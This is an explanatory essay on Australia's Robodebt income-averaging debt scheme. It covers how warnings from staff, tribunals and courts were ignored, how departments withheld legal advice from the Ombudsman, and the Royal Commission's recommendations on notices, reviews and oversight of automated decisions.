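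Some witnesses said the stress of a debt demand had led them to consider suicide. Holmes, who heard from the two bereaved mothers, held the scheme responsible for "heartbreak and harm" to the families of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the Scheme caused them". An employee described hearing several suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

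In September 2015 DHS learned that Cauzzo, one of the people who died, had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but it did not put a vulnerability indicator on his record. After his death, Tudge asked for an investigation. DHS examined whether staff had followed procedure, and its report mentioned his 2015 disclosure but did not identify the missing indicator. Holmes thought the examination was superficial. She also found that Campbell and Golightly were mainly concerned with distancing his death from the online system.

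By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed. Holmes found that he failed to order a comprehensive review or consider whether the scheme was too harmful to continue. An internal review of one case could show whether staff had followed the instructions, but DHS also needed to check whether the instructions were safe.

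### Whether people could simply call or appeal

Defenders of the scheme could reasonably reply that recipients had chances to correct a mistake. DHS wrote to them before raising a debt, and after 2017 it was much easier to speak to someone. They could ask for a review and then appeal to the AAT. Nearly half of those who received a first letter under Employment Income Confirmation never got a debt, so contacting the department must have worked for many of them.

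The opportunity to respond could not protect people who did not know they needed to make contact, who probably made up much of the 60 per cent who did not respond in the pilot. Illness, homelessness or a poor internet connection could make a person both more likely to need benefits and less likely to answer in time, so this safeguard was weakest for some of the people who most needed it.

Appealing was also hard because the notices explained so little. Someone who managed to appeal might get their own debt cancelled, but DHS would keep using averaging for everyone else. Holmes concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. Appeals are a sensible way to correct occasional mistakes, but they can't replace a check that the agency should have made in every case.

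Complaining publicly was risky. Tudge used information about recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage people from talking about them, which Holmes found was an abuse of his power. Advocacy groups could complain on recipients' behalf, but they had little more success. When the Australian Council of Social Service, the main national body for welfare organisations, wrote to Tudge in December 2016, he dealt with some practical problems but did nothing about averaging or the burden of proof.

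### Requirements for notices and reviews

The government accepted all of Holmes's recommendations, at least in principle. Those in chapters 10 to 12 of her report are mostly broad, but an agency can turn them into requirements that somebody can test before a system starts.

Recommendation 10.1 asks Services Australia to design its processes around recipients. It should avoid stigmatising language, explain itself plainly, offer contact online, by phone and in person, and avoid adding to people's stress. For a debt notice, that means setting out:

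- the earnings the agency has used for each fortnight, and where each figure came from
- how the agency calculated the debt, in enough detail for the person to repeat the sum
- what will happen if the person doesn't reply
- a phone number that reaches an official who can change the result.

Before sending any letters, the agency should test the notice and the online form with real recipients, including people who live remotely or rarely use computers. The form isn't ready if recipients can't explain afterwards what confirming a figure will do.

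Recommendations 11.1 to 11.4 cover vulnerable people. Under 11.1, the agency writes down whom it intends to exclude and, unless there is a technical obstacle, includes the mechanism for excluding them in the system's specification. A tester can then enter records that should be excluded and confirm that the system produces no letters for them. Recommendation 11.2 requires staff to record anything that might stop a person from dealing with a compliance review, whether or not their benefit comes with obligations such as looking for work. Under 11.3, vulnerability flags must not expire automatically, and staff must speak to the person before removing one. Recommendation 11.4 requires the agency to list the vulnerable groups a new programme might affect, decide how to deal with each and consult advocacy bodies about the plan.

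Even good flags cover only people whose circumstances the agency knows about. Someone who stopped receiving benefits three years ago and has since become seriously ill will probably not have one. So when a letter goes unanswered, an official should find out more before the agency does anything else.

Recommendations 12.1 to 12.3 concern advocacy groups. In the first, the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider giving advocates easier access to Centrelink, such as a national phone line. Two of the main groups had told Holmes that they could send enquiries only by email through an advisory committee. In the second, the Commission asked the government to consider a reference group to report on recipients' experiences. Both would be stronger as firm requirements. Recommendation 12.3 is firmer and calls for consultation with the main advocacy bodies before any project that changes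 the social security system. For a system like Robodebt, these bodies should see the draft letters and the rule for people who don't reply while there is still time to change both.

In chapter 18, Holmes recommends that Services Australia not start or continue recovering a debt while a person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. She also recommends that Parliament restore the six-year limit on recovering debts, which would spare people from having to find even older payslips.

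But chapters 10 to 12 do not require the agency to obtain evidence of fortnightly earnings before it raises a debt. An agency could write a kind, clear letter, answer the phone promptly and still average the income of everyone who did not reply. It also needs a rule that an official must have evidence of what the person earned in the fortnights concerned, and the power to change or cancel the debt. If the person does not answer, the official should ask the employer. If the employer can't help and there is no other reliable evidence, the agency should not raise a debt.

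This would be slow and would leave some overpayments uncollected. But staff would start with the largest gaps, as they did before 2015, and those gaps probably accounted for most of the money.

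## Acting on warnings from staff, tribunals and courts

Employees who couldn't cancel a debt could still tell a manager that the method was wrong, and recipients could challenge their debts before a tribunal or a court. Both groups were doing so by early 2017, but DHS kept averaging income until November 2019. Most of the warnings reached people who could fix only one case, or who could ignore the warning without having to explain why.

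### What staff told their managers

In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, then the DHS secretary, assured staff by email that the department was still assessing income and calculating debts as it always had. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, knew from her own work that this was wrong. The Canberra Times reported that she replied in February that others were misleading Campbell. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her email describing "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how DHS calculated debts. According to The Northern Daily Leader, she also wrote that Centrelink was effectively "stealing" from its customers.

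Taylor had told the right person. Campbell could have checked her claim by having someone compare compliance officers' old instructions with the new ones. Instead, senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

Holmes found that Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them. This criticism has held up better than Holmes's findings of deceit, because the Australian Public Service Commission also faulted Campbell's response to whistleblowers.

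The savings target probably affected the reply too, because the target depended on averaging. That year, managers improved the letters and hired people to answer the phone, which they could do without changing the target. But if they agreed that the method was wrong, they would have to tell ministers that most of the expected savings would never be made.

Melissa Donnelly, who led the main public service union, said every frontline worker she had spoken to thought it was obvious from the first day that the system wouldn't work. She said managers ignored or silenced those who objected, and threatened some of them. Donnelly had an interest in defending her members, but other public servants also told Holmes that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

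The tax office, which supplied DHS's data, gave a similar warning. In July 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a director there, asked for an assurance about how DHS was using the information. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) quotes an email from that year in which he asked DHS to "cease and desist" until the tax office had that assurance. Unlike Taylor, the tax office had some leverage, because the scheme could not run without its records. But DHS refused the request and went on raising debts from tax data for another two years.

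### Why losing at the tribunal changed so little

A recipient who disputed a debt first had to ask DHS to review it. Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the AAT and its predecessors for almost 40 years, writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that the law required one internal review but DHS in practice required two. He adds that DHS often put off making the formal decision that a person needed before going to the tribunal.

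The AAT had two tiers for social security cases. Kyrou (2024), then the AAT's president, explained the difference in his speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

| Stage | Who took part | Published? | Effect on other people's debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The recipient and DHS | No | None |
| AAT, first tier | Usually only the recipient | No | None directly |
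| AAT, second tier | The recipient and the department | Usually | Not binding, but public |
| Federal Court | The recipient and the Commonwealth | Yes | Binding on questions of law |

The AAT's decisions did not bind anyone in other cases because it conducted merits review, in which a tribunal takes the place of the original official and makes the decision again. Its decisions therefore had no more binding force in other cases than an official's would. The law did require the DSS secretary to have due regard to relevant decisions, but Holmes found that nobody had told the secretary about them.

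A recipient who won at the tribunal's first tier had no reason to appeal to the second. Only the department could take such a case further, so it controlled whether the public would hear the argument it had lost.

Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the scheme's 794,000 debts reached the tribunal's first tier, so the tribunal could directly help very few people even if it decided every case correctly.

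### How often the tribunal rejected averaging

Holmes counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the AAT was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because DHS had calculated all or part of it by averaging. In about 114 others, the AAT accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. DHS lost on this point in about 79 per cent of these decisions.

Some of the tribunal's 431 decisions declared the scheme unlawful, while others found only that the evidence for a particular debt was too weak. The count runs to 2022, so some of the decisions may have come after DHS stopped averaging.

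Other sources give different totals. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript from Parliament, the minister Bill Shorten gave 424. Carney refers to around 210 rulings against the scheme, perhaps because he counts only those that rejected averaging itself. Holmes's figure is the best documented, but by any of the three counts there were enough rulings to require a response.

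DHS relied on the tribunal decisions in its favour and, according to Kyrou, felt free to continue because not every member had rejected averaging. But The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Holmes found the 114 favourable decisions did not consider the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. The decisions were therefore weak evidence that the tribunal was divided on the law.

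A manager looking at ordinary appeal statistics would have known that DHS was losing often, but not that one rule was responsible for so many of the losses. Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported, while the scheme was running, that the AAT had set aside 960 Centrelink debt decisions out of 2,699 appeals and varied another 132. Those figures cover every kind of Centrelink debt, and the AAT can set a debt aside for hardship as well as miscalculation.

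### Carney's decisions and DHS's choice not to appeal

Carney decided the first of his five Robodebt cases on 8 March 2017. Before the hearing, he used a power to require DHS to answer particular questions of law, and he invited it to attend. DHS did not attend, and in its written submissions it did not address two of his questions or whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He reached the same conclusion four more times that year.

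DHS's lawyers found no grounds for challenging his first decision, and they reached the same view of other cases DHS lost. In each case DHS did what the tribunal had ordered, usually by getting other evidence and recalculating the debt, but it kept averaging everyone else's income.

An agency that loses a case can reasonably choose not to appeal. Under the government's litigation rules, agencies should not pursue appeals that have no reasonable prospect of success. Many losses also depend on the facts of one case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) found that agencies seldom think such decisions are worth appealing, even when they believe the tribunal was wrong.

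But Carney's reasons applied to anyone whose debt was based on averaged income. DHS should have stopped averaging if it thought he was right, or appealed if it thought he was wrong. Its lawyers could find no error in his decision, yet DHS rejected his reasoning in every other case.

A note from May 2018 suggests why DHS accepted its losses at the tribunal's first tier. In it, DHS's lawyers recommended against challenging another adverse decision because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. An appeal to the second tier would probably have produced a published decision, and either side could then have asked the Federal Court to rule on the law, so DHS avoided a binding ruling by not appealing.

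In later cases, DHS also failed to tell the AAT about Carney's decision. Holmes considered this a breach of the department's duty to litigate fairly. Other tribunal members might therefore never have seen Carney's reasoning. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews, admitted at the hearings that she had never read the decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

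DHS and DSS had arrangements that should have stopped this. DHS was supposed to refer a tribunal decision to DSS if it contained a significant error of law, raised a significant issue of policy or practice, or was likely to attract media or parliamentary attention. In the overview reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, Holmes concluded that the averaging decisions met these criteria. DSS took little interest until mid-2018, when DHS finally referred one that relied on an article by Carney. That referral led DSS to ask Clayton Utz for the advice that DSS then left in draft.

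By then Carney had left the tribunal. He learned in September 2017 that the government would not reappoint him, which looked suspicious because he had ruled against it five times. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that his departure was part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney was pleased with the timing because it let him criticise the scheme publicly several months earlier.

### Masterton and Amato

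Madeleine Masterton's Federal Court case, filed in February 2019, was harder for DHS to contain because a judge could rule publicly on the law and the department would have to follow the ruling.

After its lawyers warned that Masterton would probably win on averaging, DHS could either defend the method and get a decision, or recalculate her debt from other evidence and hope that the case would end without one. It recalculated the debt and found that she owed nothing.

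Cancelling Masterton's debt was the right thing to do for her. A government shouldn't keep someone in court over money she doesn't owe just to obtain a precedent. But DHS treated the result as a correction to her file, when the same weakness affected every debt based on averaging. It kept using averaging against other people after choosing not to defend the method in her case.

Deanna Amato's later case did produce a ruling. The Commonwealth agreed to settle after receiving the Solicitor-General's advice. Justice Davies made the agreed orders on 27 November 2019, eight days after the minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging. The orders declared that the averaged tax information could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed a debt.

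The declaration concerned only Amato's debt, and because both sides had agreed to it, the court never heard a contested argument about averaging. But the declaration was public, and the Commonwealth had conceded the point on which the whole scheme depended. This was more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. DHS had started the Employment Income Confirmation version of the scheme the month before Carney's decision, so nearly all of that version's averaged debts, probably 185,000 or more, were raised after he made it.

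Courts can act much faster. Carney gives the example of *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case about the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits to school leavers over the summer. The High Court ruled on it within months.

Victoria Legal Aid helped both recipients. Few people with a disputed debt of a few thousand dollars could afford to sue the Commonwealth, so a test case usually depends on a publicly funded lawyer choosing to bring one. Holmes recommended that the Commonwealth consider this public-interest work when it next reviewed legal aid funding.

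### The class actions and compensation

A group of recipients began a class action on 19 November 2019, the day of the minister's announcement. Amato's case had concerned one debt, but the class action sought money for everyone affected. One of its claims was unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had received money it had no legal right to keep. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose this claim. The government promised refunds soon afterwards and settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

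Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. It added a $112 million compensation fund, which BTW Media distinguishes from the refunds and cancelled debts. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He wrote that the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions", or appealed them so a court could settle the question.

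Murphy approved that settlement without seeing much of what Holmes later uncovered. According to a class-action timeline reproduced by North Coast Voices, the Royal Commission found documents that the Commonwealth had not handed over and that showed senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In September 2024 the recipients appealed against the settlement so they could allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official harms someone by deliberately or recklessly misusing public power.

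The Commonwealth agreed to settle again in September 2025. The Knox settlement added $475 million in compensation, more than four times the original fund, and cost $548.5 million in total. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the overall bill for refunds, cancelled debts and compensation at $2.4 billion.

The second settlement partly made up for the weakness of the first, but it also ended the case before a court could rule on the recipients' allegation that officials had committed misfeasance.

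### What Holmes recommended, and an early test

Two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations deal with warnings from staff. Under recommendation 13.1, Services Australia should genuinely consult frontline employees while designing a programme. Under recommendation 13.2, it should give them better ways to provide feedback once the programme is running, and managers should review that feedback and respond.

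DHS could have claimed to meet recommendation 13.2 in Taylor's case, because she gave feedback and managers met her and responded. The recommendation would be stronger if managers had to say whether her claim was true. Russell Ayres, a University of Canberra academic who once worked at DSS, suggested bringing junior employees into senior leadership meetings. That would at least make it harder for executives to say they had never heard the objection.

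The recommendations on tribunal decisions are more specific:

- **20.1:** Services Australia identifies first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and brings them to senior officers there and at DSS.
- **20.2:** Its lawyers receive training on when to recommend an appeal or refer a case to DSS, on fair litigation and on paying due regard to the tribunal.
- **20.3:** DSS has its own system for bringing every significant decision to its secretary.
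- **20.4:** The tribunal that replaces the AAT publishes first-instance social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or affect policy.

Parliament put recommendation 20.4 into the law that created the Administrative Review Tribunal. The new tribunal must publish any decision that its president considers to involve a significant conclusion of law or to have significant implications for policy or administration. It can also make an agency attend a hearing, which the AAT could not do when DHS did not attend Carney's hearings. The president can send an important case to a panel of senior members, and other members must generally take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases.

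Kyrou thought that with these powers the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. Although he was describing his own institution's powers, he acknowledged that a department could still avoid a panel decision by offering the recipient a good settlement, much as DHS tried to do with Masterton. The president could then report the problem to ministers or to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body.

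Publication of tribunal decisions depends heavily on the president's judgement. The tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025. By the end of July, it had published 104 social security decisions from its two tiers, according to Carney. Many of the other cases were probably routine, but outsiders can't check that.

An early test was income apportionment, the older practice of spreading the earnings on a payslip across several benefit fortnights. In August 2024 a ruling by a senior AAT panel cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating the affected debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that DSS announced that October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. The government later introduced legislation to retrospectively validate the collection of more than $4 billion in welfare debts, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects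 get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*.

DSS still kept to its own view over a tribunal's. But this time the ruling was public, DSS announced its disagreement, and Carney credits officials with suspending recovery reasonably promptly. Asking Parliament to settle the matter is far better than hiding it, although a retrospective law can deprive a recipient of an argument they have just won.

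### When to suspend a rule

An agency can't act on a pattern it doesn't record. DHS did not label the debts it calculated by averaging, so to count the tribunal cases for Holmes, somebody had to search the files by hand for people whose earnings were suspiciously identical every fortnight. The next system should record which rule produced each debt, so that the agency can count complaints, internal reviews and tribunal losses by rule.

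An agency should count settlements as well as rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that up to 81 per cent of Centrelink cases settle when they reach a second tribunal review, and that agencies generally don't record why. An agency that counts only rulings could make a bad rule look safe by settling every strong challenge to it.

The Ombudsman recommends that executives receive a quarterly report on tribunal outcomes. Agencies should also publish the outcome counts, with anonymised reasons for any decision that rejects a rule. They should include the cases they won, and give the tribunal both the favourable and unfavourable decisions whenever the same question comes up again.

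A staff warning needs a different response, because an employee may have misunderstood the law or seen an unusual group of cases. If the claim is specific enough to check, someone outside the programme should check it and reply in writing within a couple of weeks. Taylor's claim was easily specific enough. Under this procedure, if the check had shown she was right, the reply would have gone to the secretary and the department's lawyers as well as to her.

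When a tribunal rejects a rule for reasons that would apply to other people, the agency should have a month to choose between abandoning the rule and appealing. If it appeals, it should suspend the rule for everyone until a court decides the question or Parliament changes the law. Settling with the person who won should not end the suspension. The agency can find another suitable case and help pay for it, as the tax office has long done through its test case programme.

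This would let one tribunal member halt part of a national programme, and sometimes that member will be wrong. The agency could reduce the delay by asking for an urgent hearing before the senior panel, and it would not have to suspend anything over an ordinary dispute about one person's payslips. Waiting for more rulings also carries risk, because so few people appeal. If one debt in 2,000 reaches the tribunal, the agency may have sent out 10,000 debts under the same rule by the time it has lost five cases.

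## Answering an independent investigator

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate without waiting for a recipient to appeal. The office had received complaints about averaging by October 2016, and just before Christmas one of its investigators asked DHS what it had done to check that the debts would be accurate. On 11 January 2017 the office told both departments and their ministers that it was opening an own-motion investigation into the online system.

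By then the investigators had asked about the law. On 6 January DHS officials showed them the system and said averaging was nothing new. Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, took notes, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission later quoted. According to her list of next steps, DHS would send the provision it said allowed averaging, and one of the investigators would ask an acting counsel, apparently DHS's own, how to interpret the legislation. Three months later the Ombudsman published a report that found the debts accurate, and DHS kept averaging for more than two and a half more years.

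### What DHS supplied

DHS arranged for the investigators to work in one of its buildings, but they relied on the department to choose documents for them. On 20 January it gave them the February 2015 minute to ministers, which mentioned DSS's advice that the scheme needed legislation. Four days later it sent several pieces of legal advice from 2015, which dealt with the scheme's procedures rather than with how DHS calculated income. DHS lawyers had written about averaging earlier in January, but the department did not include that work.

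After a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff on 3 February, DHS listed what to send them. One item was any legal advice that "the department thinks would be useful", which let the department under investigation choose which advice to provide.

The Ombudsman's office also showed DHS an outline of its report on 30 January, before writing the text. Michael Robinson, a DHS manager, told colleagues that this was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He explained that the investigators were short of time, so they could copy and paste DHS's suggested wording. Jonathan Hutson, a more senior executive, wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He also disliked words such as "improve", because they implied that something was wrong.

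Agencies usually get to comment on a draft, and they should, because investigators make mistakes. Hutson and Malisa Golightly both thought the outline relied on inaccurate press reports. But correcting a fact is different from supplying the investigator's conclusions, and the emails show DHS officials trying to do both.

### How DSS withheld the 2014 advice and then explained it away

Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, the DSS group manager who had just taken over compliance policy, received the 2014 advice on Sunday 15 January. The next morning they met the Ombudsman's staff to discuss the scope of the investigation, and neither mentioned the advice.

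On 19 February Macleod asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging, "either in the past or in the context of the OCI", the online system. Anne Pulford, the DSS lawyer, found the 2014 advice and said that it fell within the request. Robert Hurman, who was preparing the response, disagreed at first because he thought Macleod wanted only advice about averaging as a last resort. Pulford's manager told her that the reason for the request did not limit what its plain words covered. She told Hurman, and he dropped his objection. At 11 am on 23 February he circulated a draft that attached both the 2014 advice and the more favourable advice DSS had obtained that January.

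By mid-afternoon the response no longer included the 2014 advice. Halbert's assistant sent Wilson only the 2017 advice for approval, and Wilson replied "Thanks – fine to go". Eleven minutes later DSS sent the response to Macleod.

The omission lasted less than a week, because Macleod had read the minute DHS had given her. On 24 February she quoted its sentence about legislation and asked DSS for the advice behind it and any related notes, documents or emails. DSS now had to produce the 2014 advice and explain why it had let the scheme go ahead anyway.

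Hurman drafted the explanation, though he had worked at the Department of Health in 2015 and had no first-hand knowledge of what had happened. He admitted it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or DHS had later changed it. Halbert replied that she thought DHS had adjusted the process and DSS had come to understand it better. In the version it sent on 1 March, DSS stated her guess as fact, writing that DHS "took DSS' concerns into account and made adjustments to the process". Wilson's only edit was to replace "smoothing" with "apportioning".

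DSS also told the Ombudsman that there was a "key difference" between the proposal its lawyers had considered in 2014 and the scheme DHS was running. It wrote that DHS now averaged a person's income only after asking them for information and finding nothing better. But the 2014 proposal also gave people a chance to respond before DHS raised a debt. DSS did not send the Ombudsman the instructions to its lawyers, which would have made this clear. It combined the 2014 and 2017 advice in a single document, as if each had answered a question about a different scheme.

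### What the Ombudsman's staff concluded and what the office published

The explanation did not mislead the investigators. In an appendix to a draft of their report from 10 March, Macleod and her legal team described how averaging worked, identified its defects and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Terry Carney had given much the same account of averaging and its defects in his tribunal decision two days earlier. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission could not explain why. Part of the reason may be that the DSS secretary had assured the office that the scheme was lawful.

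The report published on 10 April said that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". With that qualification, a debt could count as accurate even if the person did not owe it. The first person in the earlier worked example owed nothing but would have received a debt of $3,673.80. That debt meets the report's standard because it follows correctly from the tax record.

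Elsewhere the report was more careful, saying that the system could calculate a debt accurately "if the customer can collect their employment income information and enter it properly". It also criticised DHS's letters. But it treated the scheme as consistent with legislative and policy requirements, which contradicted the appendix.

When DHS quoted the Ombudsman's report, it left out the condition that the right information had to be entered. In the brief it prepared for Renée Leon that September, it wrote that the Ombudsman had found "the system could accurately calculate debts", and presented this as reassurance that the calculations matched the old manual process. The condition mattered because DHS used averaging when people had not entered any information.

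In his July 2017 lecture, the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the report for not questioning whether the process was lawful. Macleod was due to speak at the same conference. Before the conference began, Golightly suggested that Hutson call the Ombudsman and "try to impress on them that further negativity at this stage" would not help anyone.

### Where the two inquiries disagree about Wilson and Halbert

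Holmes found that Wilson and Halbert had both knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. Kilgour agreed about Wilson, on narrower grounds, but cleared Halbert.

| Conduct | Holmes | Kilgour |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioning the 2014 advice on 16 January | Both misled the Ombudsman | Neither did, because the meeting was only about the scope of the investigation |
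| The false history in the 1 March response | Both knew it was false | Wilson knew; Halbert may have believed it |
| Leaving out the instructions to the lawyers | Deliberate concealment involving both | Too little evidence that anyone intended it |

Kilgour also found that Wilson had probably removed the 2014 advice from the February response. No email shows her doing it, but she conceded in evidence that she probably had. The National Anti-Corruption Commission treated the removal and the false statements of 1 March as serious corrupt conduct.

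Wilson's lawyers pointed out that she had asked for legal advice as soon as she learned DHS was averaging, which someone planning a cover-up would be unlikely to do. She received hundreds of emails a day and had relied on her staff's draft. She also had a record of telling governments that programmes were unlawful, which had done her some harm.

The strongest evidence against Wilson is that she knew something her staff did not. By her own account, she accepted the scheme in 2015 because Golightly had promised her that it would not use averaging, and in January 2017 she learned that it did. She therefore knew that DHS had made no change that answered DSS's objection, and she had almost three hours to correct a draft that said otherwise. Kilgour thought Wilson feared being blamed for letting DSS "sleep-walk negligently" into accepting the scheme.

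Another part of Kilgour's reasoning is weaker. She thought that Wilson would have been outraged, written it down and told her secretary if the news of January 2017 had really surprised her. Plenty of people would not react that way, and asking a lawyer is a reasonable response to a surprise. But the finding about the March response doesn't depend on when Wilson first suspected that DHS was averaging.

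Halbert, by contrast, had taken over the subject about three weeks before Christmas and could not find out why DSS had changed its mind. One colleague told her he did not remember. Another, Murray Kimber, recalled in an email that DHS had "outlined a revised proposal" in February 2015. She pieced together an explanation from his email and some older ones, and offered to discuss it with the Ombudsman's staff.

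That makes it hard to call Halbert dishonest, and Kilgour was probably right to clear her. The answer was still a bad one. Halbert told Kilgour that she could not see much difference between the averaging the lawyers had rejected in 2014 and averaging as a last resort. Hurman had been honest in the draft about what DSS did not know, and Halbert should have left that uncertainty in.

### The PwC review

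DHS had also commissioned its own review from PwC. The contract, signed in February 2017, was worth $853,859 before tax and listed a final report among the deliverables. PwC proposed to ask about the legal basis for the department's compliance rules, but its work did not cover the accuracy of debts calculated by averaging. Jason McNamara, the DHS manager who set the scope, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he was mostly buying "arms, legs and brains" and had no interest in outputs.

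PwC's staff worked near Golightly's office, and she edited their slides for the minister in detail. Late on 17 April she asked them to add a clear statement, if they agreed with it, that dealing with people online was still the right approach. PwC agreed within 13 minutes. Eleven days later Shane West, a PwC partner, questioned how far the firm was "selling the message of Malisa in particular versus presenting our analysis and views".

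The firm presented its slides to Kathryn Campbell and the minister's chief of staff in April, and to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May. Meanwhile, it was finishing a report that its staff called the "non-report" because DHS had told them to title it an implementation strategy. In a 106-page draft from 30 May, the firm called the intent of the budget measures sound but said that their implementation needed a redesign and their projected savings needed a "robust revision".

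DHS never received the report. It asked PwC for the final invoice on 5 June, and PwC billed for an "implementation strategy" and an "implementation roadmap". Neither organisation has a written record of why PwC did not deliver the report, so Kilgour relied mainly on inference to conclude that Golightly had probably turned it down.

If PwC had delivered the report, it would have documented the problems with the savings and the online system in a form that an outsider could request, though it would not have settled whether averaging was lawful. The Ombudsman was independent by statute and PwC was a paid contractor, but DHS acted as if it could help write the conclusions of both.

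The Senate committee examining the scheme also had trouble getting information. Ministers refused to give it the government's legal advice, arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest.

### How an investigation can make a bad system look safer

The Robodebt Royal Commission listed the Ombudsman among the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme. In one respect, the Ombudsman's investigation made things worse. In early 2017, newspapers were attacking the scheme and DHS had no legal advice to defend it with. After April, DHS had what looked like an independent endorsement, and anyone who raised the legal question again could be told that the Ombudsman had already looked at it.

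A favourable report is good evidence about a system only if the investigator would probably have reported unfavourably on a bad one. The Ombudsman tested accuracy by comparing the debts with the information DHS held. Robodebt would have passed that test whether or not people owed the money, so the result should not have reassured anyone who doubted that they owed it.

The same problem arises when an agency answers an investigator's questions about itself. If it supplies favourable documents and holds back the others, the investigator will see much the same file whether or not the system is lawful. The investigator's involvement then makes the agency's account more credible.

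### Recommendations 21.1 to 21.5

The Robodebt Royal Commission made five recommendations about the Ombudsman:

- **21.1:** Secretaries and agency heads have a statutory duty to ensure that their organisations use their best endeavours to assist an Ombudsman's investigation. Public servants in those organisations have a matching duty.
- **21.2:** The Ombudsman gets a further power to obtain information, equivalent to one in the Auditor-General Act.
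- **21.3:** An agency's legal division oversees its responses to own-motion investigations.
- **21.4:** The Ombudsman keeps a log of communications with the agency during an own-motion investigation.
- **21.5:** The Ombudsman's powers to refer matters to the AAT, or recommend that an agency do so, extend to the tribunal that replaces it.

In February 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented all five. Kilgour considered them sufficient to prevent a repeat of Wilson's conduct, which seems optimistic.

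The duty to assist probably wouldn't deter someone prepared to lie, since deliberately misleading the Ombudsman could already be a crime. It should help more with people like Hurman, who was looking for a reason to read a request narrowly. An official who must use their best endeavours to assist cannot easily leave out a relevant document because of how the investigator worded the question.

Recommendation 21.3 would have had mixed results in 2017. DSS lawyers correctly said that the 2014 advice was covered by the first request, but they told Hurman that releasing it was his decision. If the lawyers had controlled the response, Macleod would probably have received the advice in February. But Pulford wrote a paragraph explaining why the two pieces of advice were consistent, and a DHS lawyer who saw the March response did not object. The lawyer overseeing a response should therefore not be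 the one who wrote the advice in question.

A log would make it easier to notice that an agency had answered only part of a request. Macleod asked for documents related to the 2014 advice and did not get the instructions. A column for outstanding items would have shown that they were missing. The Ombudsman should also record each change an agency proposes to a draft, whether the office accepted it, and why. Such a record would at least have explained the missing appendix.

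### Direct access to files, data and code

The Ombudsman could already formally demand documents, but an investigator has to know a document exists before asking for it. Macleod learned of DSS's warning from a sentence in a minute that a different department had given her. An investigator who could search DSS's files for "averaging" would not have needed that luck, and would have found the instructions alongside the advice.

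Investigators also need access to data, because reading a system's rules, or even its code, shows only whether the system does what its designers intended. The Robodebt investigators examined the business rules and were satisfied with them. To find out whether people owed the money, they needed a random sample of averaged debts and the employers' payslips for the same fortnights. DHS had already compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014 and found that they almost never matched.

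Agencies will object that this kind of access is intrusive and exposes private records and confidential legal advice. The Ombudsman can protect both by keeping the records secure and publishing only its conclusions. DSS sent its advice in 2017 on the condition that the Ombudsman's office would not disclose or mention it. That condition is reasonable for the text of the advice, but it shouldn't prevent the Ombudsman from reporting that a serious legal doubt exists.

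The Ombudsman's staff had worked out that averaging was unlawful even without better access, so better access alone would not have been enough in 2017. The office also needed a rule for what to do when its own legal analysis contradicted the department's assurance. It could have published the disagreement, obtained an outside barrister's opinion, or used its referral powers to try to get the question before the tribunal. If none of these could be finished by April, the report should have said that the legality of averaging was unresolved and made no finding that the debts were accurate.

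## Setting legal rules for automated decisions

Parliament can also make rules about automation, so that oversight depends less on an investigator obtaining the right file. Australian law has let computers make social security decisions since 2001. By November 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), 46 Acts contained powers to automate decisions. Parliament added these powers one at a time, and Australia still has no general law on how agencies must use them.

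### How a computer's output becomes an official's decision

Social security law gives most decisions to a departmental secretary, who can delegate them to staff. Parliament added section 6A to the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 so that the secretary could also arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law treats each of those decisions as the secretary's own.

Some powers in other Acts cover only specific decisions, while others also cover administrative actions, such as opening an investigation. Newer powers tend to come with safeguards. For example, a 2024 Act that created a register of text-message sender names requires the communications regulator to announce on its website that it uses automation and to list the relevant provisions.

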